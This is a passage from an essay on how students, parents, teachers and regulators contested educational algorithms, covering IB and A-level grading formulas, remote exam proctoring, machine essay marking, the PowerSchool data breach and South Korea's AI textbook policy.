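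The IB results came out in early July, a month before Scotland's. They dismayed thousands of students and teachers, and thousands of people signed an online petition for fairer grades. But O'Hare and Amparbeng point out in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that students had no obvious place to protest. The IB had its headquarters in Switzerland, ran its assessment from the United Kingdom and kept offices on three continents, and no politician was responsible for it. Norwegian graduates and their parents wrote to their education ministry, which wrote to the IB asking for an explanation.

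Norway's data protection authority had more power. Norway applies the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which treats grades as personal data that organisations must process fairly, accurately and transparently. In early August the authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to grade Norwegian students again. It objected that school context was not reliable evidence of an individual's ability, and that a good student at a school with weak past results would get a lower score. It also found that the IB had explained too little about its method. The IB had until 21 August to reply.

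On 17 August the IB announced an adjustment and promised that nobody's grade would fall. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, suggested that the Norwegian case might have been one reason. England reversed its grades the same day, after a week of headlines about grading formulas, so it is hard to say which pressure led the IB to act. *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called the adjustment only a partial response and asked whether the British data regulator would have to investigate.

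This was only a concession, because the IB never withdrew its formula. The people who signed the petition could not vote out the IB's managers, and no legislature could overrule those managers. The signatories' best chance was a regulator that could act only on data protection grounds, in a country with 41 IB schools. The IB had cited Ofqual's approval in its defence. Ofqual was reportedly looking into the IB's grades within a week of the results, and a month later it was defending the grades it had overseen itself.

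### Separating the method from the handling

Anthony Kelly compared the English and Irish systems in *A tale of two algorithms* (2021). In BERA's *The great algorithm fiasco*, which summarizes that work, he argues that the English collapse revealed policymakers' long-standing mistrust of teachers. He would have spent the money on training schools to use mock exams and students' earlier results when predicting grades. He also mentions the possibility of using GCSE results, which the students had at least earned themselves.

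Kelly's explanation fits Ireland only in part. Ireland gave teachers' marks more weight than England did, and its grades survived. But the Irish government also distrusted the estimates enough to lower nearly 70,000 of them. It had good reason, since the unadjusted estimates would have raised the share of Higher Level results at the highest grade from 5.9 to 13.4 percent. Irish teachers also had doubts about grading their own students, because they feared that parents would lobby them. Kelly is also wrong that England relied on teachers' grades for all classes of fewer than 15. Ofqual did so only for the smallest classes and blended teachers' grades with the formula for the others.

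The IB case is more informative about the method. It differed from England in who made the decision, when the results came out and how many countries they covered, and it used coursework that students had done. Yet Norway's regulator made much the same objection as the pupils in Glasgow, that a school's past was deciding a student's grade. Since the objection recurred in such different settings, it probably comes from the method. The institutions' responses depended on who was in charge. A British minister gave way completely within days, while the IB, a private body that voters could not remove, made a partial change after six weeks.

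England and Ireland differed in their formulas, warning time and university admissions, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The cases were also not independent, because Irish ministers removed schools' past results from the grading model after English students had protested against their use. The quiet response in Ireland that September was therefore partly a result of the English revolt, and it does not show that the Irish public would have accepted the original model.

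## School software that spread despite complaints

Ireland kept its calculated grades by removing the feature that had caused the most anger in England. Other educational algorithms have stayed in use despite complaints, with little change. Students petitioned in 2020 against software that monitored them while they sat exams at home, but universities were still signing contracts for it in 2026. More than 20 American states use computers to help mark their tests. After inBloom closed, other companies kept school records, and they now hold far more than inBloom ever did. A hacker claims to have stolen tens of millions of these records.

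### How exam-monitoring software works

When campuses closed in 2020, universities needed a way to stop students from cheating in exams they took at home. Some paid proctors (invigilators) to watch by webcam. Others bought software that picks out suspicious moments for a person to check, which *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) calls automated proctoring.

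Exam proctoring software uses the student's own webcam and microphone. Before the exam, it searches the webcam picture for a face and may withhold the questions until it finds one. During the exam, it tracks the student's head and eye position and picks up noise. It flags anything outside the range it treats as normal, such as a face that disappears, a long look away from the screen or a loud sound. The teacher sees the flags and decides whether the student cheated. Many universities also use a lockdown browser, which stops students from opening other programs during the exam.

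Exam-monitoring software flags behavior that isn't cheating in itself. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a student whose software flagged the noise of the younger siblings she was looking after, and others whose disabilities make them fidget or look away. They interviewed 16 American students who had official adjustments for a disability. One said, "when you're being watched, you can't breathe", and several feared that their anxiety would look like cheating. Some programs also detect darker faces less reliably. One study of 357 students in four courses found that the software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often than others.

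It is also unclear how many cheats the software catches. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues gave 30 computer-science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands a test under Proctorio, one of the best-known programs. They asked six to cheat and five to act nervous but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. The experiment was small and its students were unusually good with computers, but the researchers knew who had cheated, which a university almost never does. The software may still deter people who believe it works.

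### Petitions and partial withdrawals

Remote proctoring software spread quickly. EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine on university technology, reported from an April 2020 poll that 54 percent of institutions were using some form of remote proctoring and another 23 percent were planning or considering it. George Veletsianos reported that he and Royce Kimmons searched the websites of 2,155 colleges in the United States and Canada and found that nearly 63 percent used proctoring software.

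Petitions followed that autumn. At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Sameer Khan learned that Proctorio would monitor his midterm in economic statistics. He read about the data it took from students' computers, borrowed a spare laptop for the exam and started a petition on 30 September, according to The Daily Illini's *Students petition to ban Proctorio amid privacy concerns*. Four months later the university announced that it would not renew its emergency contract beyond the summer of 2021. Inside Higher Ed reported that administrators cited "significant accessibility concerns", but they were also looking for a replacement, according to The College Post's *University of Illinois UC to Discontinue Proctorio Over Privacy Concerns*.

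A petition at the City University of New York (CUNY) drew almost 29,000 signatures against a rival program, Proctortrack. The university's lawyers had already decided that teachers could not force students to accept such programs' terms and had to offer another form of assessment. In October 2020 someone sent emails containing racial slurs from Proctortrack's support address. The Brooklyn College Vanguard reported that CUNY then dropped its plan to introduce the program, citing "recent events". Both the security breach and the petition gave CUNY reason to do so, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Students still had to use other monitoring tools, such as Respondus, for some exams (CUNY SPS, *Students worry about privacy as CUNY backtracks from Proctortrak*).

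Illinois and CUNY count as wins for opponents of proctoring software. At the University of Colorado Boulder, students also petitioned in 2020, and a working group in the engineering college recommended against Proctorio because it was invasive. The university nevertheless kept its campus licence for four years. Shortly before the 2023-24 academic year, its leaders decided to let the licence expire in August 2024 because the price was high and few courses used the program. In autumn 2023, 21 percent of students used Proctorio, down from 34 percent in spring 2021. CU Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* also lists harm to students' learning experience among the reasons, after low use and cost. The business school, which accounted for 73 percent of the courses using Proctorio, kept it.

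The student council of the University of Amsterdam sued to stop the university from using proctoring software and lost on appeal in June 2021. The judges accepted that large numbers of students could not enter university buildings for exams, according to Ad Valvas, the independent newspaper of VU Amsterdam. England had been able to fall back on teachers' grades in August 2020, but the University of Amsterdam's only alternatives were to cancel the exams or replace them with essays and projects, which would have meant redesigning courses.

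### Two students who took their cases further

Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, objected only to the room scan. Both of the university's monitoring programs and its testing office's human proctors asked students to turn the camera around the room before an exam. In January 2021 Ogletree disputed a syllabus policy on these scans, and the professor removed it three days later. On the morning of a February test, the testing office wrote that a proctor would check Ogletree's surroundings anyway. Ogletree replied that confidential tax forms were lying around the bedroom and that there was no time to put them away. When the proctor asked for the scan, Ogletree complied. It lasted less than a minute, and other students taking the test could see it.

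In August 2022 Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the scan violated the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the state. The university had argued that a scan was too routine to be a search, and compared it with the home visits to welfare recipients that the Supreme Court had allowed. In the amended opinion in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), Calabrese replied that the spread of cameras gives the state no right to look inside a home. He then weighed the student's privacy against the university's need to prevent cheating. The scan was short and its aim was legitimate, but the student had only two hours' notice, and the university offered little evidence that scans work. Teachers could also choose whether to use them, which suggested to him that they were not essential.

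EPIC, which had filed a complaint against five proctoring companies in 2020, said the ruling could significantly reshape remote proctoring at state universities. But the order Calabrese issued that December only barred Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room without consent or a reasonable alternative. He refused to extend it to anyone else because Ogletree's was the only objection on record. The university did change its policy, though the judge had no evidence on how the new one worked. His reasoning may also protect schoolchildren less, because he distinguished Ogletree, an adult who had chosen to enrol, from pupils in compulsory education, whose privacy American courts protect less strongly while they are at school.

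Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams because Proctorio did not recognise her face. She suspected that her skin colour was the reason and complained to the university, which denied it. She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in December 2022 found enough evidence to presume discrimination, partly because research had shown that face recognition tends to work worse on darker skin. It gave the university ten weeks to refute the presumption. The institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines (Erasmus Magazine, 2022).

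The final ruling, in October 2023, mostly favoured VU Amsterdam. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university showed other causes for the student's login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute did not blame VU for relying on Proctorio's assurances in an emergency. But it found that the university took seven months to start dealing with her complaint, and it attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU apologised in its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), and described the finding as one about insufficient care.

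Pocornie's case shows how hard it is to prove bias from one person's experience. The study of 357 students could compare groups, but one student cannot know whether the program would have found her face if she had been white. The university and the company also held most of the relevant data.

### Why monitoring lasted

Monitoring software is still common at universities, though there seems to be no recent count of how many use it. Ohio University announced in *Updates to online proctoring* (2026) that Proctorio would replace Proctortrack, which CUNY had rejected nearly six years earlier. Students would pay $3 an exam instead of about $6. A committee of faculty and staff compared the products. The university did advise teachers to reserve paid monitoring for high-stakes exams, to limit students' costs and anxiety.

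Attitudes to exam proctoring also appear to have softened. Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, surveyed 102 students in 2020 and found that 52 percent thought it too invasive, while 41 percent thought it a sensible trade between privacy and exam integrity. Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Examining the Examiners*, repeated the survey with 127 people in 2024, and 77 percent accepted the trade. The researchers attributed the change to the convenience of taking exams at home and to growing resignation.

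However, almost three-quarters of the first group were aged 18 to 24, compared with fewer than one in ten of the second, and only about a fifth of the second were current students. Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other test-takers, but with so few students they could have missed one. They also found that monitoring programs still averaged 1.5 out of five stars in Google's extension store. Many people evidently accept that exams must be supervised but dislike the software that does it.

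The students who opposed monitoring lacked most of the advantages the A-level students had. Each flag went to one teacher about one student, who had to argue her own case, whereas in England 281,000 grades fell on the same morning. No single official could end the practice, either. The Dutch education minister told parliament in 2022, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, that institutions were responsible for keeping students safe from discrimination and handling complaints. At Cleveland State, individual teachers even chose which program to use. Amsterdam had no workable alternative to the software while its buildings were closed. Once campuses reopened, universities could hold exams in halls again, but by then many students rarely encountered the software and no longer needed to fight it.

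A more visible failure occurred in February 2025, when technical faults disrupted California's new bar exam, which people must pass to practise law there. Candidates could take it remotely or in person, but all sat it at about the same time, under one body, the State Bar. The State Bar sued the company that ran the exam, and the company agreed to pay $5.25 million and waive a $1.36 million bill, according to ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*.

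In September 2020, Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter, a University of British Columbia employee who had criticized its software. The case lasted five years and ended in a confidential settlement in which no money changed hands (Friesen, 2025, *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit*). Some students sued exam-monitoring companies. Respondus settled a class action under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, but denied breaking the law. The law does not cover most public universities (Respondus, *BIPA Settlement*).

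### Teaching a computer to mark essays

Essay-marking programs are trained on essays that people have already marked. Texas's system, for example, started from 3,000 answers with human marks, according to the student newspaper Scot Scoop. A typical program measures features of each answer, such as its length, range of vocabulary and resemblance to highly marked answers, then searches for the combination of measurements that best reproduces the human marks. The developers test that combination on essays the program has not seen. If its marks agree with people's about as often as two people agree with each other, they use it on the remaining answers. People also mark a share of the answers.

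The program therefore learns what essays with high marks have in common, which is not quite the same as what makes an essay good. Two essays may have similar length and vocabulary even though one argues carefully and the other rambles. This matters less when few pupils know how the program works. If teachers train pupils to write long sentences full of rare words, the measurements may no longer reflect quality.

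Australian teachers emphasized this problem when officials proposed machine marking for NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests. ACARA, the authority in charge of the tests, had published an evaluation in 2015 that found the software as good as human markers, and it planned to introduce the software gradually. According to a fact check by ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, a person and a computer would both mark every essay in 2018, and a person would check any script the computer could not handle.

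The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, commissioned a critique from Les Perelman, an American specialist in writing assessment. His *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (October 2017) attacked the 2015 evaluation, which he called "massively incomplete", according to the union's summary, *Opposition to NAPLAN Online and robot marking grows* (2017). He argued that computers could detect only superficial features of writing, that foreign evidence showed them discriminating against some social groups, and that their use would encourage bad teaching. ACARA's results addressed only part of this criticism. A program may match human marks on essays that pupils wrote for human readers, but the match may weaken once pupils know that a computer will mark them. iTnews' *NAPLAN authority finds software can mark exams as well as teachers* reported that ACARA was still looking for ways to test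 that effect.

The Education Council, which included the country's federal and state education ministers, rejected machine marking in December 2017 and announced the decision the following month. ACARA still thought the method viable, but told iTnews that the decision was meant to "allay" concerns (*Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*). The union said that parents and principals had supported its campaign. The campaign succeeded without any visible harm to pupils, since none had yet received a computer's mark. The union had to persuade only one council, and the alternative was to keep paying human markers. The decision may not last. A 2022 white paper, described in the University of Sydney's *White paper urges governance for AI grading technologies*, judged machine marking "highly likely" to reach Australian schools.

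### Texas and Massachusetts

In 2023 Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include essays in every tested grade. Officials estimated that marking them by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. From spring 2024 a computer marked most written answers, while people still marked about a quarter. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported the change in the week pupils sat the tests, although the state had tried the system on a smaller round of resits the previous December. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, accused the state of introducing the system quietly and objected to the lack of transparency and the risk of bias.

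Texas replied that computer scoring was old and common. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a leaflet from the state's regional education centre ESC Region 13, listed California, Florida and Virginia among at least 21 states with similar systems. In New Jersey, an education department spokesperson said computers alone had marked about 90 percent of the essays in the state's tests the year before, according to the newsletter ClassCloud.

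School districts led the resistance in Texas. They had a stake in the scores because the state rates each district partly on its test results, and a poor rating can lead to state intervention. Several districts sued in 2024 to stop the state from publishing that year's ratings, citing the computer marking among their complaints, but in July 2025 an appeals court let the state publish them, The Texas Tribune reported. Dallas asked the state to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Dallas presumably sent the tests whose scores looked too low, so that share is not an error rate for the whole state, but it suggests that districts able to check could find many doubtful marks.

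English students in 2020 could compare the formula's grade with their teachers', but Texas pupils usually received only one score, so most families could not tell what a human marker would have given. Texas did have a single decision-maker, the education commissioner, Mike Morath, but he defended the system and the courts backed him. The state could have gone back to human markers, but it would have had to find the extra money every year. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the dispute was "fundamentally about public trust" and doubted that the state still had that trust, but distrust alone has not changed the policy.

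In July 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her pupils' essay scores made no sense. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread the essays and gave six out of seven to one that had scored zero. ClassCloud reports that she then reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the system had taken marks off pupils who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. Cognia, the company that ran the marking, investigated and rescored the affected essays by early August. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) put the number of misscored essays at about 1,400 out of 750,000, or 0.2 percent.

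The state said the fault had affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. That seems inconsistent with 1,400 essays, or nearly ten per district, unless most of the corrections left students' overall results unchanged. Either way, few families had reason to protest, because the error affected a few scattered students rather than a whole class or year, and the state corrected it before most parents could have heard of it. The state issues preliminary results to districts so that they can find such mistakes. A teacher found this one by reading her students' work, and neither the company nor the state had noticed it.

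### PowerSchool and the data parents feared losing

inBloom's opponents had feared that one big store of pupils' records would attract thieves. PowerSchool, which schools use for registers, grades and other records, already held about 13 million children's details in 2014 and has since grown much bigger. Workplace Privacy Report, a legal blog, cites figures of more than 16,000 customers serving 50 million American students by the time of the breach. The privacy laws that states passed after inBloom left districts free to keep their records with companies like it.

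On 19 December 2024 an intruder used a stolen employee password to enter PowerSchool's customer-support portal. A tool in the portal let the company's engineers into schools' databases to fix problems, according to TechTarget, and the intruder used it to export whole tables of students' and teachers' details. PowerSchool noticed nine days later, according to the law firm Proskauer, and disclosed the theft on 7 January. In a ransom demand, the hacker claimed to have taken the records of 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers in more than 6,500 districts in the United States and Canada, according to Tom's Guide's *More than 70 million students and teachers had their personal data stolen*. Nobody has published a confirmed total. If the claim is right, the theft affected more than five times as many students as were enrolled in inBloom's nine partner states.

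School districts told TechCrunch's Carly Page that the hacker had taken all their historical records, in some cases going back more than a decade, so some of the people affected must have been adults who had left school years before. Her article, *PowerSchool data breach victims say hackers stole 'all' historical student and teacher*, lists Social Security numbers and grades among the data. The hacker had used roughly the same kind of technical-support access that inBloom's staff once had.

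Districts complained and lawyers took an interest, but there seems to have been no large campaign to make schools abandon PowerSchool. Fear of a breach had helped to close inBloom, but PowerSchool, a bigger system, stayed in use after an actual breach, most likely because schools depended on it. New York could delete its data from inBloom without any teacher noticing, because teachers had not started to use it. A district that dropped PowerSchool in January 2025 would have had to move its registers, timetables and grades to another company in the middle of the school year, without recovering any stolen records. Districts had also bought PowerSchool separately, so no legislature or minister could settle the matter with one decision. For most families, the harm was a notice that someone might one day misuse their details, and no child's university place was at stake.

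### Software that scans pupils' accounts

Some schools use software that scans pupils' emails and documents for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, then alerts staff. Students and civil-liberties groups object that it makes pupils afraid to write honestly and can send private writing to the wrong adults. Unlike inBloom's defenders, supporters of this software can describe a particular child whom an alert might save. A false alarm usually stays between a family and a school, and each district chooses the software itself, so many parents rarely share the same grievance at the same time. Schools could switch the software off without disrupting lessons, but an official who did so might have to explain the decision after a suicide.

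Court cases over pupils' accounts have mostly led to payments. According to Bursor & Fisher's *Google Education Privacy Settlement Approved* (2025), an Illinois judge approved an $8.75 million settlement in October 2025 for students who had used Google's school accounts. The case was brought under the same biometric law as the one against Respondus. Google's school accounts remain in use across the country.

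## South Korea's AI textbooks, 2023 to 2025

Individual districts and universities had chosen to buy most of the software that outlasted its critics, so no single vote could remove it. South Korea's government instead planned to require every school to adopt AI textbooks, starting in March 2025. That August, the National Assembly revoked the books' status as textbooks, leaving each school free not to use them. Parents and teachers had campaigned against the books for more than a year. But in the same period the president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and lost office, and the party that opposed the books won the election that followed, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved.

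### How software became a textbook

In its June 2023 plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (교육부, 2023), South Korea's Education Ministry admitted that the digital textbooks used in ordinary schools since 2018 differed little from the printed ones and gave every pupil the same material. In 2022 only about 13 percent of older primary pupils, 15 percent of middle-school pupils and 9 percent of high-school pupils had opened them. The ministry proposed software that would adapt to each pupil. It also hoped that better teaching in public schools would reduce family spending on private tutoring, which gives richer children an advantage.

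Korean schools must use textbooks, but other "educational materials" are optional, so the software's legal category determined whether schools had to use it. The ministry proposed widening the definition of a textbook to include software that uses AI to fit lessons to a pupil's ability. It invited comments from 29 June to 8 August 2023 and recorded in its draft decree, *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안* (교육부, 2023), that the consultation had produced nothing worth noting. As in England in 2020, hardly anyone objected while the plan was still a technical document.

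Presidential Decree No. 33829 gave AI textbooks legal status as textbooks on 24 October 2023. The ministry had invited publishers to submit AI textbooks for certification before then, so the National Assembly's research service later questioned whether the products were legally textbooks at the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Was It a Textbook at the Time of the Certification Announcement?*. Five days before the decree, officials had told publishers that every school would have to adopt the books.

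The first books covered mathematics and English for the third and fourth grades of primary school, and mathematics, English and computing for the first years of middle and high school. There was also a Korean-language book for pupils in special education. The Korea Times' *AI digital textbooks to be introduced in schools from 2025* (2023) reported that nearly all subjects would follow by 2028, except music, art, physical education and ethics. The ministry left out first- and second-graders because it considered them too young, and said that schools would keep using paper books alongside the software for the time being.

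### What the books were meant to do

A pupil would answer some questions on a topic. The software would combine the score with a record of how the pupil worked, including time spent, exercises skipped and wrong answers retried. Based on this, it would give slower pupils more practice on basic concepts and faster pupils essay tasks or discussion topics. An AI tutor would answer questions and give hints.

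Teachers, parents and pupils would each see the results on their own dashboard. One mock-up in the ministry's plan showed a child who got 92 percent of simple additions right but only 55 percent of two-digit subtractions, and forecast that learning to borrow from the tens column would raise the subtraction score to 80 percent. In another, a teacher could read that a girl's English reading score had dropped 15 points in a month because she lacked words for travel and food and had trouble with infinitives. The software suggested 15 vocabulary questions and a video. The ministry offered no evidence that software could make such precise diagnoses and forecasts.

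The ministry's list of required data included each pupil's sex and region, answers to surveys about feelings, and time spent active while logged in. Publishers would run the software and store the records, and a public data hub would combine records from different publishers for national analysis. The ministry barred publishers from using the data for their other products or sending it abroad. Even so, the hub had much in common with inBloom, and it would have been compulsory nationwide.

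The 2023 plan included an initial budget of about 25 billion won (roughly $20 million) for the data platform, help for developers and the certification process. Spending on the whole project, including preparing schools, soon grew far beyond that. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that the government allocated at least 533.3 billion won in 2024 alone. State auditors later put total spending from 2023 to 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, or about $1 billion.

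Schools would also pay a subscription for each pupil. The audit cited forecasts that the annual cost would rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won in 2028. The ministry expected the regional education offices to pay this from their general grants and told them so without consulting them first (The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*).

### Opposition in 2024

The first organized opposition to attract wide attention came from parents. In spring 2024 a parent named Kang started a petition on the National Assembly's website asking the ministry to at least postpone the books. It passed 50,000 signatures on 27 June, enough to send it to the Assembly's education committee. It finished with 56,505.

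Kang wrote mostly about screens. The Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Children's Digital Addiction"... AI Textbook Opposition Petition Surpasses 50,000* quotes him describing "almost daily family conflicts" over his children's phones and asking why schools should require more time on devices. He wanted scientific proof that pupils learned better from digital textbooks than from printed ones before the ministry went ahead. On parents' internet forums, others worried about eyesight, attention and reading. Unlike inBloom's opponents, who feared a future leak, these parents were objecting to a problem they already saw at home, and it had little to do with AI.

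The committee did not have to act on the petition, and the ministry kept to its timetable for 2025. The regional superintendents of education had more influence, since their offices would have to pay. In October they asked the ministry to reconsider the subjects planned for 2026 onwards, though not the 2025 launch. On 29 November the ministry dropped Korean language and home economics from the plan (The Asia Business Daily). It also postponed social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*.

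The Seoul Teachers' Union surveyed 555 teachers who had examined the finished books in an online preview in December, and 90 percent opposed introducing them. The teachers rated the books 1.9 out of 5 on average for personalized learning, and 83 percent considered them supplementary material rather than textbooks. Teachers who answer a union's survey are probably more critical than most, but these teachers had at least seen the product. The union complained that the new functions were worse than the AI programs teachers were already using, so it was not hostile to AI in general.

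The Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union surveyed 2,626 teachers, and 98.5 percent said their training for the AI textbooks had been insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union also formed a committee with 127 civic groups to stop the textbooks.

By then the campaign was difficult to separate from national politics. Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly impeached him on the 14th. The Asia Business Daily's *"Complete Rejection of Yoon's Education Policy"... Fierce Standoff Over 'AI Textbooks'* reported that the larger union demanded his resignation and rejected his education policies at a press conference on 10 December. That month the opposition parties, which held a majority in the Assembly, passed a bill to reclassify the books as educational material. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok,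 vetoed it.

### One semester of optional use

In January 2025 the ministry retreated and let each school decide whether to use the books that year. This was a limited win for opponents. The veto kept the books' legal status intact, so the ministry could still have made them compulsory in 2026.

When term began in March, 33 percent of schools had adopted the books (The Korea Herald). The ministry attributed the low figure to parents' worries about screens and personal data and to criticism from the opposition (Yoo, 2025, *AI textbook project hits snag in South Korea on pushback by parents*). Adoption also followed regional politics. In Daegu, where Yoon had won 75 percent of the vote, 98 percent of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject. The share was 12 percent in Gwangju, 9 percent in South Jeolla and 8 percent in Sejong, all more liberal areas. Such large differences would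 be unlikely if schools had decided independently, so local education offices probably had a lot of influence.

Auditors found that at schools that had adopted the textbooks, an average of only 8.1 percent of pupils used them on more than ten days from March to the end of May, and an average of 60 percent never logged in. Among first-year high-school pupils, 73 percent never opened the English textbook.

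The publishers replied that schools had begun using the books in earnest only in May, which would mean that the auditors had mostly measured the delays at the start. That objection is fair, and the delays were real. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) lists technical failures among the reasons for the books' downfall. But the auditors also surveyed 513 mathematics and English teachers in late July, when the delays mattered less. Only 14.5 percent were still using the books, and only 5.4 percent of those in high schools. The most common reason for not using them, given by 53 percent, was that they were just digital copies of the paper ones. The ministry had identified the same fault in its previous digital textbooks two years earlier.

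Some of the faults came from haste. The ministry asked publishers in August 2023 to start developing the books but did not give them key technical standards until December, and they then had to redesign their systems. The auditors also faulted the ministry for skipping a pilot. The 2023 plan had scheduled about six months for teachers to test the certified books before launch, but the auditors judged the actual testing inadequate. The ministry held 22 meetings and forums on the project in 2023 without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory.

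Nobody seems to have measured whether pupils learned more or less with the books. In a survey by the textbook association and the publishers, more than 75 percent of teachers who actively used the books found them useful (Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025)). That figure excludes teachers who had given up on the books, just as Summit's survey of teachers at its own training excluded those who had given up on its product. Non-users were more than twice as likely as users to worry about literacy and concentration. Using the books may have reassured teachers, or worried teachers may have avoided them.

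### The law of August 2025 and the case against it

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president on 4 June. On 4 August, his party passed an updated version of the vetoed bill. It limited textbooks to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Because this definition is in the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, a later minister cannot restore the software's textbook status with another decree.

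Under the law, schools could still use the books if their management committees approved, but they would have to find the money themselves. A high-school computing teacher told Choi that without textbook status it was "almost impossible to use them in class". The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'* reported that the change would remain in force until the end of 2027, which suggests the Assembly may have to reconsider the question, though other reports give no end date.

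The People Power Party, which had been Yoon's, argued that the law would deprive poorer pupils of opportunities. Yoon's education minister, Lee Ju-ho, had similarly warned that letting regions choose would widen the gaps between them. The argument has some merit, because software that adapted to each child could give families who cannot afford a tutor some of what richer families buy, and national funding would have spared poor schools the cost. But it depends on the software helping poorer pupils, and most of them had never logged in. They may have lost a chance of better teaching, but there is no evidence that the software had helped them yet.

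The publishers objected that the government was scrapping the textbooks without proper verification. They said the state had put 1.2 trillion won into the project and the industry over 800 billion. Park Jeong-gwa, head of the publisher Chunjae Textbook, argued that two months of real use was too short to blame the books for digital addiction, and asked for another year's trial (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Redefined as 'Educational Materials'... Rapid Passage Expected*). About 5,000 publishing and software employees rallied outside the Assembly on 21 July.

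The publishers were right that nobody had tested the books properly. Kang had made the same complaint a year earlier, when the ministry could still have run a trial at much less cost. Ko Min-jung, one of the Democratic Party's leading critics of the books, had also said on the radio that schools should try them selectively before the government decided. The voluntary semester could have been that trial, but too few pupils used the books to show much about their effect on learning.

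### Public pressure and the change of government

The order of events helps to separate the parents' influence from the politicians'. Kang's petition passed its threshold more than five months before martial law, but the ministry did not change its plans for 2025 in that time. Its only concession before the crisis was to cut back the later subjects, after a request from the superintendents, who had to protect their budget as well as answer to parents.

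The opposition's bill also predated the crisis. The Asia Business Daily's *Rising Conflict Over AI Textbooks* shows that in November the parties were already fighting over rival bills, one to downgrade the books and one from the People Power Party to confirm them as textbooks. The opposition's bill would probably have passed even without martial law, but Yoon would almost certainly have vetoed it, as his stand-in did. The opposition lacked the two-thirds of votes needed to override a veto. New York's legislature had ended inBloom without such resistance, while Korea's faced the threat of a presidential veto until June 2025.

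Without the impeachment, the books would probably have become compulsory in the first subjects in March 2025. The petition might have helped to win further delays, and the cost of a trillion won a year might have persuaded the regional offices to push for more of them. Teachers could also have left the software unopened, as most did even in schools that had chosen it. But the ministry had kept its earlier digital textbooks for years despite very low use.

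The campaign may still have mattered. Opposition lawmakers used the arguments that parents and teachers had been making, surveyed both groups in December, and could present their bill as a response to public concern. The auditors linked the ministry's retreat in January to growing opposition in the Assembly. It is impossible to measure how much of that opposition came from sincere concern about schools and how much from a wish to defeat Yoon's flagship reform, and new governments often drop their predecessors' projects even when no one has petitioned against them.

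Jefferson County's school-board election left a similar doubt about why inBloom lost there. Korea's election was about an impeached president, and textbooks can't have decided many votes. Parents deserve some credit for making the books optional, but the law that ended the books' status as textbooks probably depended on electing a new president.

### Lawsuits, remaining use and new plans

Several publishers had sued the ministry in April 2025 over the switch to voluntary use. In November, publishers filed a constitutional complaint against the law. Some teachers, parents and students joined them, so families were divided. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that more than ten companies, including YBM and Dong-A Publishing, sued for about 200 billion won ($129 million) in damages in June 2026 because a ruling on the complaint could take two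 years or more. The companies had agreed not to publicize the suit because they still depend on the ministry and schools for business.

The companies argue that they invested because the government had promised them a market. Some have since cut jobs, and Woongjin Thinkbig has left the AI textbook business. *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (Hong, 2026) reported that Chunjae Education and Mirae N, which probably lost the most, were preparing their own suits. If the courts side with the publishers, taxpayers will pay again for books that most pupils never opened. Schools could easily fall back on paper textbooks, which they had never stopped using.

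Schools can now use the AI books only as supplementary material. Before the law passed, Seoul's education office had declined to take applications for the second semester of 2025 until the books' status was clear. In December 2025, the auditors published their findings at the Assembly's request. They told the ministry to pilot new kinds of textbook, set technical standards before inviting bids, and discuss costs with the regional offices.

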